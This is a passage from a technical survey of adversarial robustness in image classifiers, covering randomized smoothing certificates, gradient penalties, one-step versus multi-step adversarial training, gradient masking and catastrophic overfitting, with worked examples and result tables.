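One NeurIPS reviewer objected that a set with zero volume can still be close to every input. For example, the points of a grid with spacing 1 have no area, but no point in the plane is more than about 0.71 from one of them. The relevant quantity is the volume within 2ε of the bends, which Pal and Vidal do not bound. The meta-reviewer also found the case for some of the assumptions unconvincing.

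Even a flat decision boundary would not be enough, because the tangent can misplace the boundary. Suppose a one-feature classifier has the score x below x = 1 and the score 1 + 0.1(x − 1) above it. Its boundary is the point x = 0, which has no bends. At x = 1.5, the score is 1.05 and the slope is 0.1, so the tangent predicts a margin of 0.85 after an attack with a budget of 2. The attack actually moves the input to x = −0.5 and changes the class. The linearisation error is large because the function bends between the input and the boundary.

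As evidence, Pal and Vidal reproduce plots of a CIFAR-10 network's decisions around randomly selected images. Each plot is a two-dimensional slice along the FGM direction and a random direction perpendicular to it, and the decision boundaries look nearly straight. But each slice covers only two of 3,072 dimensions and extends only to ε, not 2ε. A multi-step attack can also move in directions that a random slice is unlikely to contain. In their NeurIPS rebuttal, Pal and Vidal say that efficiently checking that an input is far from the edges of its linear region is an open research question.

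Research on linear regions suggests that these edges are usually very close. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the average distance from an input to the nearest edge in an untrained network is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, and finds that this distance stays roughly the same during training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) reports a similar upper bound, with constants close to 1 throughout training. In a network with 1,000 neurons, the nearest edge would therefore be about 0.001 away, but the tangent must hold over 8 units in the game at ε = 4.

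Most of these edges are bends in the function away from the decision boundary, and each may change the gradient only slightly. The distances therefore rule out exact linearity, but they don't establish whether a tangent is accurate enough to predict an attack's effect. For the network that separates 0 from 1, the 37.9-point error under PGD is direct evidence that the tangent is not accurate enough.

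### A guarantee for Gaussian smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that does not require linearity. They start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier that outputs the class f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each feature of the input. If f chooses class A with probability p > ½ under this noise, the smoothed classifier outputs A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

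R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

To prove this, they look for the worst possible f. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. The set of points that f assigns to A has probability p under the original cloud, and the attacker hopes that it has a low probability under the moved one. The worst set contains the points that are most likely under the original cloud relative to the moved one, up to a total probability of p. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the set ends at a plane perpendicular to δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier, for which the probability of A falls to

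Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is about 0.64. After a perturbation of length 0.3, class A still has a probability of at least 75%.

Pal and Vidal assume that the classifier is linear near the data, whereas Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about it and find that a linear classifier is the worst case. The proof by Cohen and colleagues does not depend on how the attacker finds δ, so the number of gradient steps is irrelevant. If f is linear, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged, and R equals the exact distance to the boundary, m(x)/‖w‖₂.

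The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network f, and it is much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 features, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about a third of one brightness level.

### The cost of the guarantee

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

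Sampling also limits the radius, because the lower bound on p stays below 1 even if all 100,000 samples agree. R therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, so larger radii need more noise, which makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and 12% at a radius of 3, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

Prediction without a certificate is faster. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%.

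More recent methods remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to denoise, before classifying. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, also let the noise level vary between images. A second smoothed model chooses the level, and its own certificate guarantees that the choice stays the same within a certain radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The share of ImageNet images with a correct and certified prediction was:

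| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ of 0.5 or 1.0 for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The zero is due to the sampling limit. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 samples, which allow a radius of at most about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Their method gives up some accuracy at small radii to certify large ones with the same model. On CIFAR-10, it took about 23 seconds per image, compared with 14 for standard smoothing on the same hardware.

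On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25. Pal and Vidal's higher figure, 94.0% under PGD at ε = 4, is not directly comparable because it comes from a two-class task, one attack and a linearised score.

### Linearity as a shortcut to certification

Because sampling is slow, some researchers have returned to linear approximations. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) linearise all layers except the last at the original input. They then estimate p from a formula and samples that do not go through the network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the time per image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7.

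The linear approximation has to hold across the range of the noise, which is far larger than the certified perturbations. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28, while the largest ℓ2 radius they report is 1. Their main theorem bounds the error of a later step in the calculation but not the error of the linear approximation.

Their own comparison suggests that this error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling with σ = 0.5 certified a correct majority on only 8.4% of images, even at radius zero, while the linearised method certified 85.4%. At a radius of 0.5, the figures were 0.8% and 81.1%. Direct sampling estimates the probability required by Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, so the linearised method's much higher figures should not count as guarantees for the smoothed classifier.

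## Early one-step training and gradient penalties on deep networks

Training a two-class linear classifier on FGSM examples minimises its exact worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same procedure to deep networks in 2014, although FGSM only approximates the worst case there. Other researchers used the linear analysis to replace the attack with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Both approaches depend on the network being close to linear within the perturbation budget, but training can make it less linear. By 2018, experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had shown that one-step training could leave a network with almost no protection against multi-step attacks.

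### From the closed form to a gradient penalty

For a linear classifier, worst-case training adds ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss function. A network has no single weight vector w, but its loss has a gradient g at each input x. Let s be the vector of signs of g, so that FGSM moves the input to x + εs. If the loss is smooth, then

L(x + εs) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½ε² sᵀHs + …

where H is the Hessian of the loss at x. The term ε‖g‖₁, which equals ε(s·g), is the rise that the linear approximation predicts. When ε is small enough to ignore the later terms, training on FGSM examples minimises L + ε‖g‖₁.

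The penalty appears even though training usually treats the perturbation as fixed when updating the weights. A very small change in the weights leaves the signs in s unchanged, so it changes s·g and ‖g‖₁ by the same amount.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove this for any norm, with a penalty on the dual norm of the gradient. The penalty has weight ε/2 if clean and perturbed inputs each contribute half of the loss, as in the training method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

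Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that, for d input features, ε‖g‖₁ grows only like √d in ReLU networks with random initial weights, because the size of those weights is usually set to shrink like 1/√d. This corrects the prediction Goodfellow and colleagues made from the linear model, that an attacker's effect grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed the same √d growth in trained networks when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels, though strong PGD training eventually removed it.

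If the budget is large, the gradient penalty can be misleading even on a linear classifier. The worked example with weights (2, −1, 0.5) had a margin of 0.6. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, FGSM lowers this margin by 1.05 and causes an error. Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten changes no prediction, with or without the attack, but it raises the worst-case logistic loss from 0.94 to 4.51. But L + ε‖g‖₁ falls from 0.81 to 0.03, because the loss is almost flat where the classifier is confident. On this input, a gradient penalty would therefore favour the larger weights, while FGSM training would not because it uses the loss at the perturbed input.

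### Penalties and one-step training at a small budget

Lyu, Huang and Liang used the link between attacks and gradient penalties in 2015 but did not compare the two in experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, using networks with six convolutional layers. They trained some networks with ℓ1 or ℓ2 gradient penalties, some on one-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks and some on seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. They attacked every network with PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness levels.

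Training with a gradient penalty and training on the corresponding one-step attack gave almost the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability when their strengths matched. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these networks are vulnerable mainly because of the first-order term.

That conclusion depends on the budget. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times as large as their 0.5%, so if the curvature stays the same, the first-order term grows about sixfold and the second-order term about 39-fold. The methods may therefore agree at 0.5% without agreeing at 8/255.

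The experiments also showed a weakness unrelated to the size of the budget. As training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A penalty acts only on the gradients at training images, so small gradients there do not guarantee small gradients on new inputs.

### Gradient penalties tested with one-step attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added λ‖g‖₂² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This is "double backpropagation", which Drucker and LeCun introduced in the early 1990s to help networks generalise. Because the penalty is squared, it pushes the gradient's length down with strength 2λ‖g‖₂, so it acts like training against ℓ2 attacks with a large budget where the gradient is steep and a small one where it is shallow.

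They compared the penalty with FGSM training at ε = 0.3 and with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. They used three datasets: MNIST, photographs of house numbers, and images of letters. They reported accuracy under FGSM and under a one-step attack that aims for a chosen wrong class. They tested each network on examples computed for itself and for every other network.

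The penalised networks were generally the most accurate on FGSM examples computed for other networks at budgets above 0.3, though FGSM-trained networks were sometimes slightly more accurate at smaller budgets. Attacks computed directly on the penalised networks did more damage, and the resulting examples fooled all the other networks equally well.

The distilled networks seemed to resist FGSM on MNIST and the letters, but their gradients were so small that they rounded to zero, and the attack left the images unchanged. When Ross and Doshi-Velez used perturbations from another network, the apparent robustness disappeared. Gradients this small are an extreme form of the flat loss in the linear example.

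They also ran two multi-step attacks, but judged accuracy a poor measure for these because the perturbed images often looked more like the attacker's target than like the original. Instead, they asked people how reasonable the network's mistakes were. The experiments therefore support gradient penalties mainly against one-step and transferred attacks. They also chose the λ that did best against FGSM examples from other networks, which favoured transferred attacks.

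### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, were the first to apply adversarial training to a network the size of Inception v3, an image classifier for ImageNet. They replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial versions and gave these a weight of 0.3 in the loss. The limit on how much each pixel could change varied randomly between images, up to 16 brightness levels.

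Their attack takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It has the same form as FGSM, but it lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. They evaluated the network on 50,000 images with this attack and with an iterative version that changes each pixel by one brightness level per step. The iterative version takes 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16.

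| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step | One-step adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative | One-step adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy under the one-step attack close to the clean accuracy of 77.6%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. It made little difference against an iterative version of FGSM. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained network had 23.2% accuracy under this attack, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 25.9%.

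One-step training can fail even when the test budget is small, as it did at ε = 2. The training budgets went up to 16, and any curvature that training creates near an image also affects attacks with smaller budgets.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but saw no benefit and suggested that much larger models might be needed. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later reported the first PGD training at ImageNet scale, using 53 graphics cards.

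### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples and found that the networks classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label. If the perturbation is predictable enough, a network can learn to infer the label from it.

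Kurakin and colleagues say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. In the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked at ε = 0.3. The attack caused many more errors than leaking prevented, which explains why nobody had noticed the effect. Kurakin and colleagues found that leaking vanished with attacks that did not use the true label or that took many steps, and they recommend using the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

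*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack does not use the true label, so a leaked label cannot fully explain it. The paper suggests that after one-step training, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

This explanation fits the Taylor expansion of the loss. The first-order term ε‖g‖₁ is never negative, so FGSM can lower the loss only if the higher-order terms outweigh it. Whatever the reason, then, a network that does better on FGSM images than on clean ones is far from linear within the perturbation budget.

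### FGSM training and PGD training compared

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD and classified clean digits poorly. Their main PGD-trained network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

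On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255. They tested a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
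| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

The wide FGSM-trained network gets every image wrong under 20-step PGD, which is worse than the ordinary network, even though its FGSM accuracy is far higher than the PGD-trained network's. Its FGSM accuracy is almost five points above its clean accuracy, which is the label-leaking effect. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. They add that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

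They use Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, to explain why the quality of the training attack matters. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact worst case, then updating the weights to lower the loss there also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for an update at some other point, such as a poor FGSM example.

PGD doesn't meet the conditions exactly either, because it may stop at a local maximum and ReLU networks are not smooth, so the case for it is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. This makes it less likely that PGD regularly misses much worse perturbations, though they acknowledge that isolated ones could exist.

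### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain the failure by showing that one-step training can reach a low loss through two very different kinds of solution. In one, the network has no high-loss points within the budget, so every attack fails. In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum, high-loss points remain, but the gradient at the input leads the one-step attack away from them.

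A network with one input feature shows how this can happen. Suppose its margin near a training input is 0.5 + 10δ and the budget is 0.1. FGSM moves to δ = −0.1, where the margin is −0.5. Training could fix this error by reducing the slope, but it could also reverse the slope within 0.01 of the input and leave it at 10 elsewhere. The margin at the input is still 0.5, but FGSM now moves to δ = +0.1, where the margin is 1.3. The logistic loss on the FGSM example falls from 0.97 to 0.24, although the network still misclassifies the point at δ = −0.1, where the margin is −0.3. The gradient at the input is as large as before, while the linearisation error γ of the margin has risen from 0 to 1.8.

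A gradient penalty can fail in a similar way. If the same network is flat within 0.01 of the input, the penalty is zero, but the margin still falls to −0.4 at δ = −0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues noted this kind of sharp curvature near training points, and gave FGSM training, distillation and networks with saturating units as examples.

Raghunathan and colleagues also give a general reason why training finds such solutions. The loss under a particular attack is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training tends to favour weights for which this bound is loose because their training loss is unusually low. Minimising an upper bound has the opposite effect, because a loose upper bound overstates the worst-case loss. Using their own upper bound, they trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer and proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%.

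### Measuring the loss of linearity

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

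The average gradient norm was higher in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10. It should have fallen if one-step training had worked as a gradient penalty. The attack failed because the loss near the images was sharply curved, not flat.

One-step perturbations computed on the network were weak even against undefended networks, so it had done more than learn to recognise one kind of perturbation. The perturbations gave an Inception v4 network an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

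Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST after FGSM training with ε = 0.3, even though they used predicted labels to prevent label leaking. In two of their convolutional networks, the share of the iterative attack's loss that FGSM reached fell from 17% and 25% to 0%. In a fully connected network, it fell from 49% to 16%. They describe the fully connected network as very close to linear after training and therefore less prone to the problem. Randomly dropping some input pixels during training reduced the problem in one convolutional network but brought only marginal benefits in the others.

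### Random first steps and transferred attacks

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the input, an attacker can move away before calculating it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack that uses half of the budget for a step with random signs and the other half for a gradient step from the new point. In the one-feature example, the random step moves 0.05 to the left or right. If it goes left, the gradient step reaches δ = −0.1 and causes the error, but if it goes right, the gradient step returns to the original input and fails.

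An attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different network, whose gradients the defence has not affected. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that their FGSM-trained MNIST network made slightly more errors on such transferred examples than on examples computed on the network itself. Kurakin and colleagues expected their ImageNet network to resist attackers without access to it, because it resisted one-step attacks, and multi-step attacks transferred poorly between networks.

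Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/256. They also trained a second type of network, Inception ResNet v2, in the same way as the first. The error rates were:

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
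| One-step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Transferred attacks are weaker than direct ones against the ordinary networks, as expected, but stronger against the networks with one-step training. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step also worked better than a step along the gradient at the image.

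A random first step does not always expose the problem. On the wide FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy only from 95.1% to 95.0%, although PGD reduced it to 0%. FGSM examples transferred from an ordinary network of the same type reduced accuracy further, to 53.7%. PGD examples from an independently trained copy of the FGSM-trained network reduced it to 0%, which suggests that such networks share weaknesses.

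Training on the randomised attack does not reliably protect against multi-step attacks either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and its accuracy was more than 90% under the randomised attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Later researchers found that training with one-step attacks can also work for a while and then suddenly fail.

The paper's solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these by changing its own gradient. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under the paper's transferred attacks fell from 40.8% with ordinary one-step training to 33.4%. The error rate under the direct one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%, partly because the network saw fewer such examples in training. The direct one-step attack also reached 18% of the iterative attack's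 loss, up from 7%. A direct one-step test would rank the ensemble-trained network as less robust, although it resists transferred attacks better. Neither network withstands multi-step attacks computed on the network itself.

### Signs of gradient masking

These failures are cases of gradient masking. In their study of published defences, Athalye and colleagues list five signs of it:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
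- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not succeed on every input.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Increasing the budget does not make the attack more successful.

Each sign means that an attack has missed adversarial examples it should have found. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image uniform grey, so an attack with a larger budget that still fails on some images must be searching badly.

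The signs are informative only with a suitable attack. In the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under the one-step attack stayed at about 74% as the budget rose from 2 to 16. The ordinary network's accuracy also hardly changed, because a single long step can overshoot, so comparing budgets is more useful with a multi-step attack.

An FGSM-trained network may also show no sign of masking under PGD. The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues resisted FGSM, but PGD found an error for every image. In such cases the gradient is misleading at the original input but useful elsewhere, so a multi-step test is enough to reveal the true robustness. Other defences also block multi-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They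 broke six of these completely and one partially. They concluded that PGD training does not mask gradients.

They warn that their list may not cover every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree rather than as something a network either has or lacks. The problem has persisted. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking in a recent defence's original evaluation. One test plots the loss around an input, and for this defence the plot showed a spiky surface with many local minima. Much of the spikiness came from the defence's random processing of the image, and the surface became far smoother when the randomness was switched off.

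### How well gradient penalties hold up

Gradient penalties have better support than FGSM training at large budgets, but the evidence comes from an easier test. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, penalties protected networks against PGD about as well as PGD training did, and results were essentially the same for other attacks. However, the attack budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, and the experiments predate AutoAttack.

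Unlike a gradient penalty, FGSM training can lower its objective by making the second-order term of the loss expansion, sᵀHs, strongly negative, which bends the loss downwards along the attack direction. A gradient penalty omits this term, so it doesn't directly encourage this bending, but it doesn't prevent it either. Its protection at 8/255 therefore depends on how much curvature the trained network has.

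*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) continued work on such penalties, while other researchers began to penalise curvature or changes in the gradient's direction. For any network trained with a gradient penalty, PGD should start from random points, because training has made the gradient at the original input small. Transferred attacks and attacks that use no gradients can then reveal any errors that PGD missed.

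## Catastrophic overfitting in one-step adversarial training

The early experiments tested FGSM-trained networks only at the end of training, when they had no resistance to PGD at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) also measured robust accuracy during training and found that such networks can be reasonably robust for a while, then lose all of their robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). They called this catastrophic overfitting. A one-step analysis describes the network quite well before the collapse but is badly wrong afterwards, even though the data, attack and training procedure haven't changed.

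### What happens during the collapse

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. After the full course of FGSM training, the network had 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they stopped training just before accuracy under PGD collapsed, the network had 71.14% and 38.86%. Seven-step PGD training gave 82.46% and 50.69%, so FGSM training had reached about three quarters of PGD training's robust accuracy before the collapse. Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapse may be why earlier attempts at FGSM training failed. Some choices of learning rate, step size and number of epochs make the collapse more likely.

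In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training data and poorly on new data. In catastrophic overfitting, robust accuracy falls to zero even on the training images, because the network has overfitted to the perturbations that FGSM produces rather than to the images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how linear the network was before and after the collapse. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 for a loss that is linear throughout the budget. In an 18-layer residual network with ε = 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23 and changed the results on test images as follows:

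| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM, so one step solved the inner maximisation almost as well as many steps.

Catastrophic overfitting seems not to occur when the perturbation budget ε is small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training did about as well as PGD training up to ε = 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, though they did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

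### A worked example

Suppose that FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves an input in some direction, and that the margin after moving each feature by t in that direction is

m(t) = 0.3 − 16t + 160t²

The slope at the input is −16, so the linear analysis predicts a margin of 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3 at the FGSM point, t = 0.1. The true margin at that point is 0.3, the same as at the input, so the attack fails. But the margin is negative for every t between 0.025 and 0.075. PGD with steps of 0.025 reaches t = 0.025 and then t = 0.05, where the margin is −0.1 and the slope is zero. It stops there, and the model misclassifies that point.

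The linearisation error γ along this line is 160 × 0.1² = 1.6, which equals the predicted drop in the margin. The margin bound is therefore 0.3 − 1.6 − 1.6 = −2.9, so it does not guarantee robustness. A failed one-step attack would prove robustness only if it left a margin above 2γ = 3.2.

Here the gradient at the input points towards the error but FGSM's step jumps over it, whereas in the earlier example of a degenerate minimum the gradient led FGSM away from the error. More steps do not help if each is too long. With steps of 0.1, PGD moves to t = 0.1, where the slope has become +16, and then back to t = 0. It alternates between these two points forever, and the margin is 0.3 at both.

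FGSM training favours this kind of curve because it computes the loss only at t = 0.1. If the margin fell in a straight line with slope −16, the logistic loss there would be 1.54, but the curvature reduces it to 0.55. The loss at t = 0.05 is higher, at 0.74, but it does not affect training.

### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked for such errors in real networks. For each image that a network classified correctly both before and after FGSM, they tested 100 points on the line between the original and the FGSM image. Their measure, distortion, is the share of these images with an error somewhere on the line. In the worked example, the errors lie between a quarter and three quarters of the way along.

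They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255, using FGSM with a random start. Distortion appeared in epoch 22, as accuracy under seven-step PGD fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robust accuracy recovered. Distortion returned soon after epoch 70, and the network never regained its robustness. Networks trained with two-step PGD or the multi-step method TRADES never had distortion.

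During the final collapse, PGD found smaller perturbations, as expected if the errors lay well inside the budget. Wong and colleagues had seen the same change in their networks. The gradients at the images also grew, and their squared norm peaked at about 35 times its earlier value. FGSM was failing on a steep, curved loss surface, as it had in the ImageNet networks of Tramèr and colleagues.

The timing shows only that distortion and the collapse occur together. To test whether the fixed step length is to blame, Kim and colleagues changed the length and kept the direction. Their method computes the usual FGSM perturbation, checks a few evenly spaced points along it and trains on the nearest one that the network gets wrong. If the network classifies them all correctly, it trains on the full perturbation. The test accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

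| Training | Clean | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, three points checked | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% |

The method prevented the collapse with only one gradient per attack, though it gave lower robust accuracy than PGD training. It also makes the training perturbations smaller on average, which could have prevented the collapse by itself. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran FGSM training with a budget that matched this average in each epoch but was the same for every image. That network still collapsed, so the method worked because it chose the length separately for each image.

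### Does training only at full length cause the collapse?

Wong and colleagues had suspected that catastrophic overfitting came from a lack of variety in the training examples. When FGSM starts from the original image, it almost always lands on a corner of the allowed box, so a network could learn to be robust only at the corners.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by modifying PGD training. They ran the ten-step attack, then moved the result to a corner of the box before training on it. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training and 0.00% after FGSM training. Training only at corners therefore does no harm when the attack uses several gradients to choose the corner.

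This result is compatible with the finding of Kim and colleagues that the fixed length is the problem. FGSM training combines full-length perturbations with a direction taken from a single gradient, and the two experiments each changed one of these. Either a better direction at full length or a better length in the original direction prevented the collapse.

The worked example can show only the second remedy. Every feature in it moves in proportion to t, so moving the PGD result at t = 0.05 to a corner gives the FGSM point again. In a network with thousands of inputs, PGD can reverse direction on some features and so reach a different corner.

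### One filter is enough

It is hard to find what produces the curvature in a large network, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a very small one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255. It had a single convolutional layer with four filters, followed by a ReLU. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image. Between epochs 5 and 6 the network collapsed as the larger ones had, with PGD accuracy and gradient alignment falling together.

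One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights grew much larger than those of the other filters, and so did the weights the network applied to its output. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

The filter has this effect because it switches ReLUs on and off. On an unperturbed image, its output was below the threshold for most patches, so most of its ReLUs were off. With a little random noise added, nearly half were on. Each patch whose ReLU is on contributes a copy of the filter to the gradient, so the gradients with and without noise came from largely different patches.

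For a network with one filter, non-overlapping patches and output weights of equal size, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is the number of patches that are on both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the two separate counts. If 4 of 100 patches are on without noise, 49 are on with noise and 2 are on in both cases, the cosine is 2/√(4 × 49), or about 0.14. The filter's size cancels out here, but with four filters the largest dominates the gradient.

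The growth of this filter is also consistent with the earlier bound on γ for networks with one hidden layer, because that bound increases with the input and output weights of the units that switch.

The experiment shows that catastrophic overfitting can occur without depth or overparametrisation (many more weights than the data require). A one-step analysis may therefore not remain valid during training, even for a simple architecture. The zeroed-filter result concerns linearity, not robust accuracy, so it does not show that removing the filter would restore robustness. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

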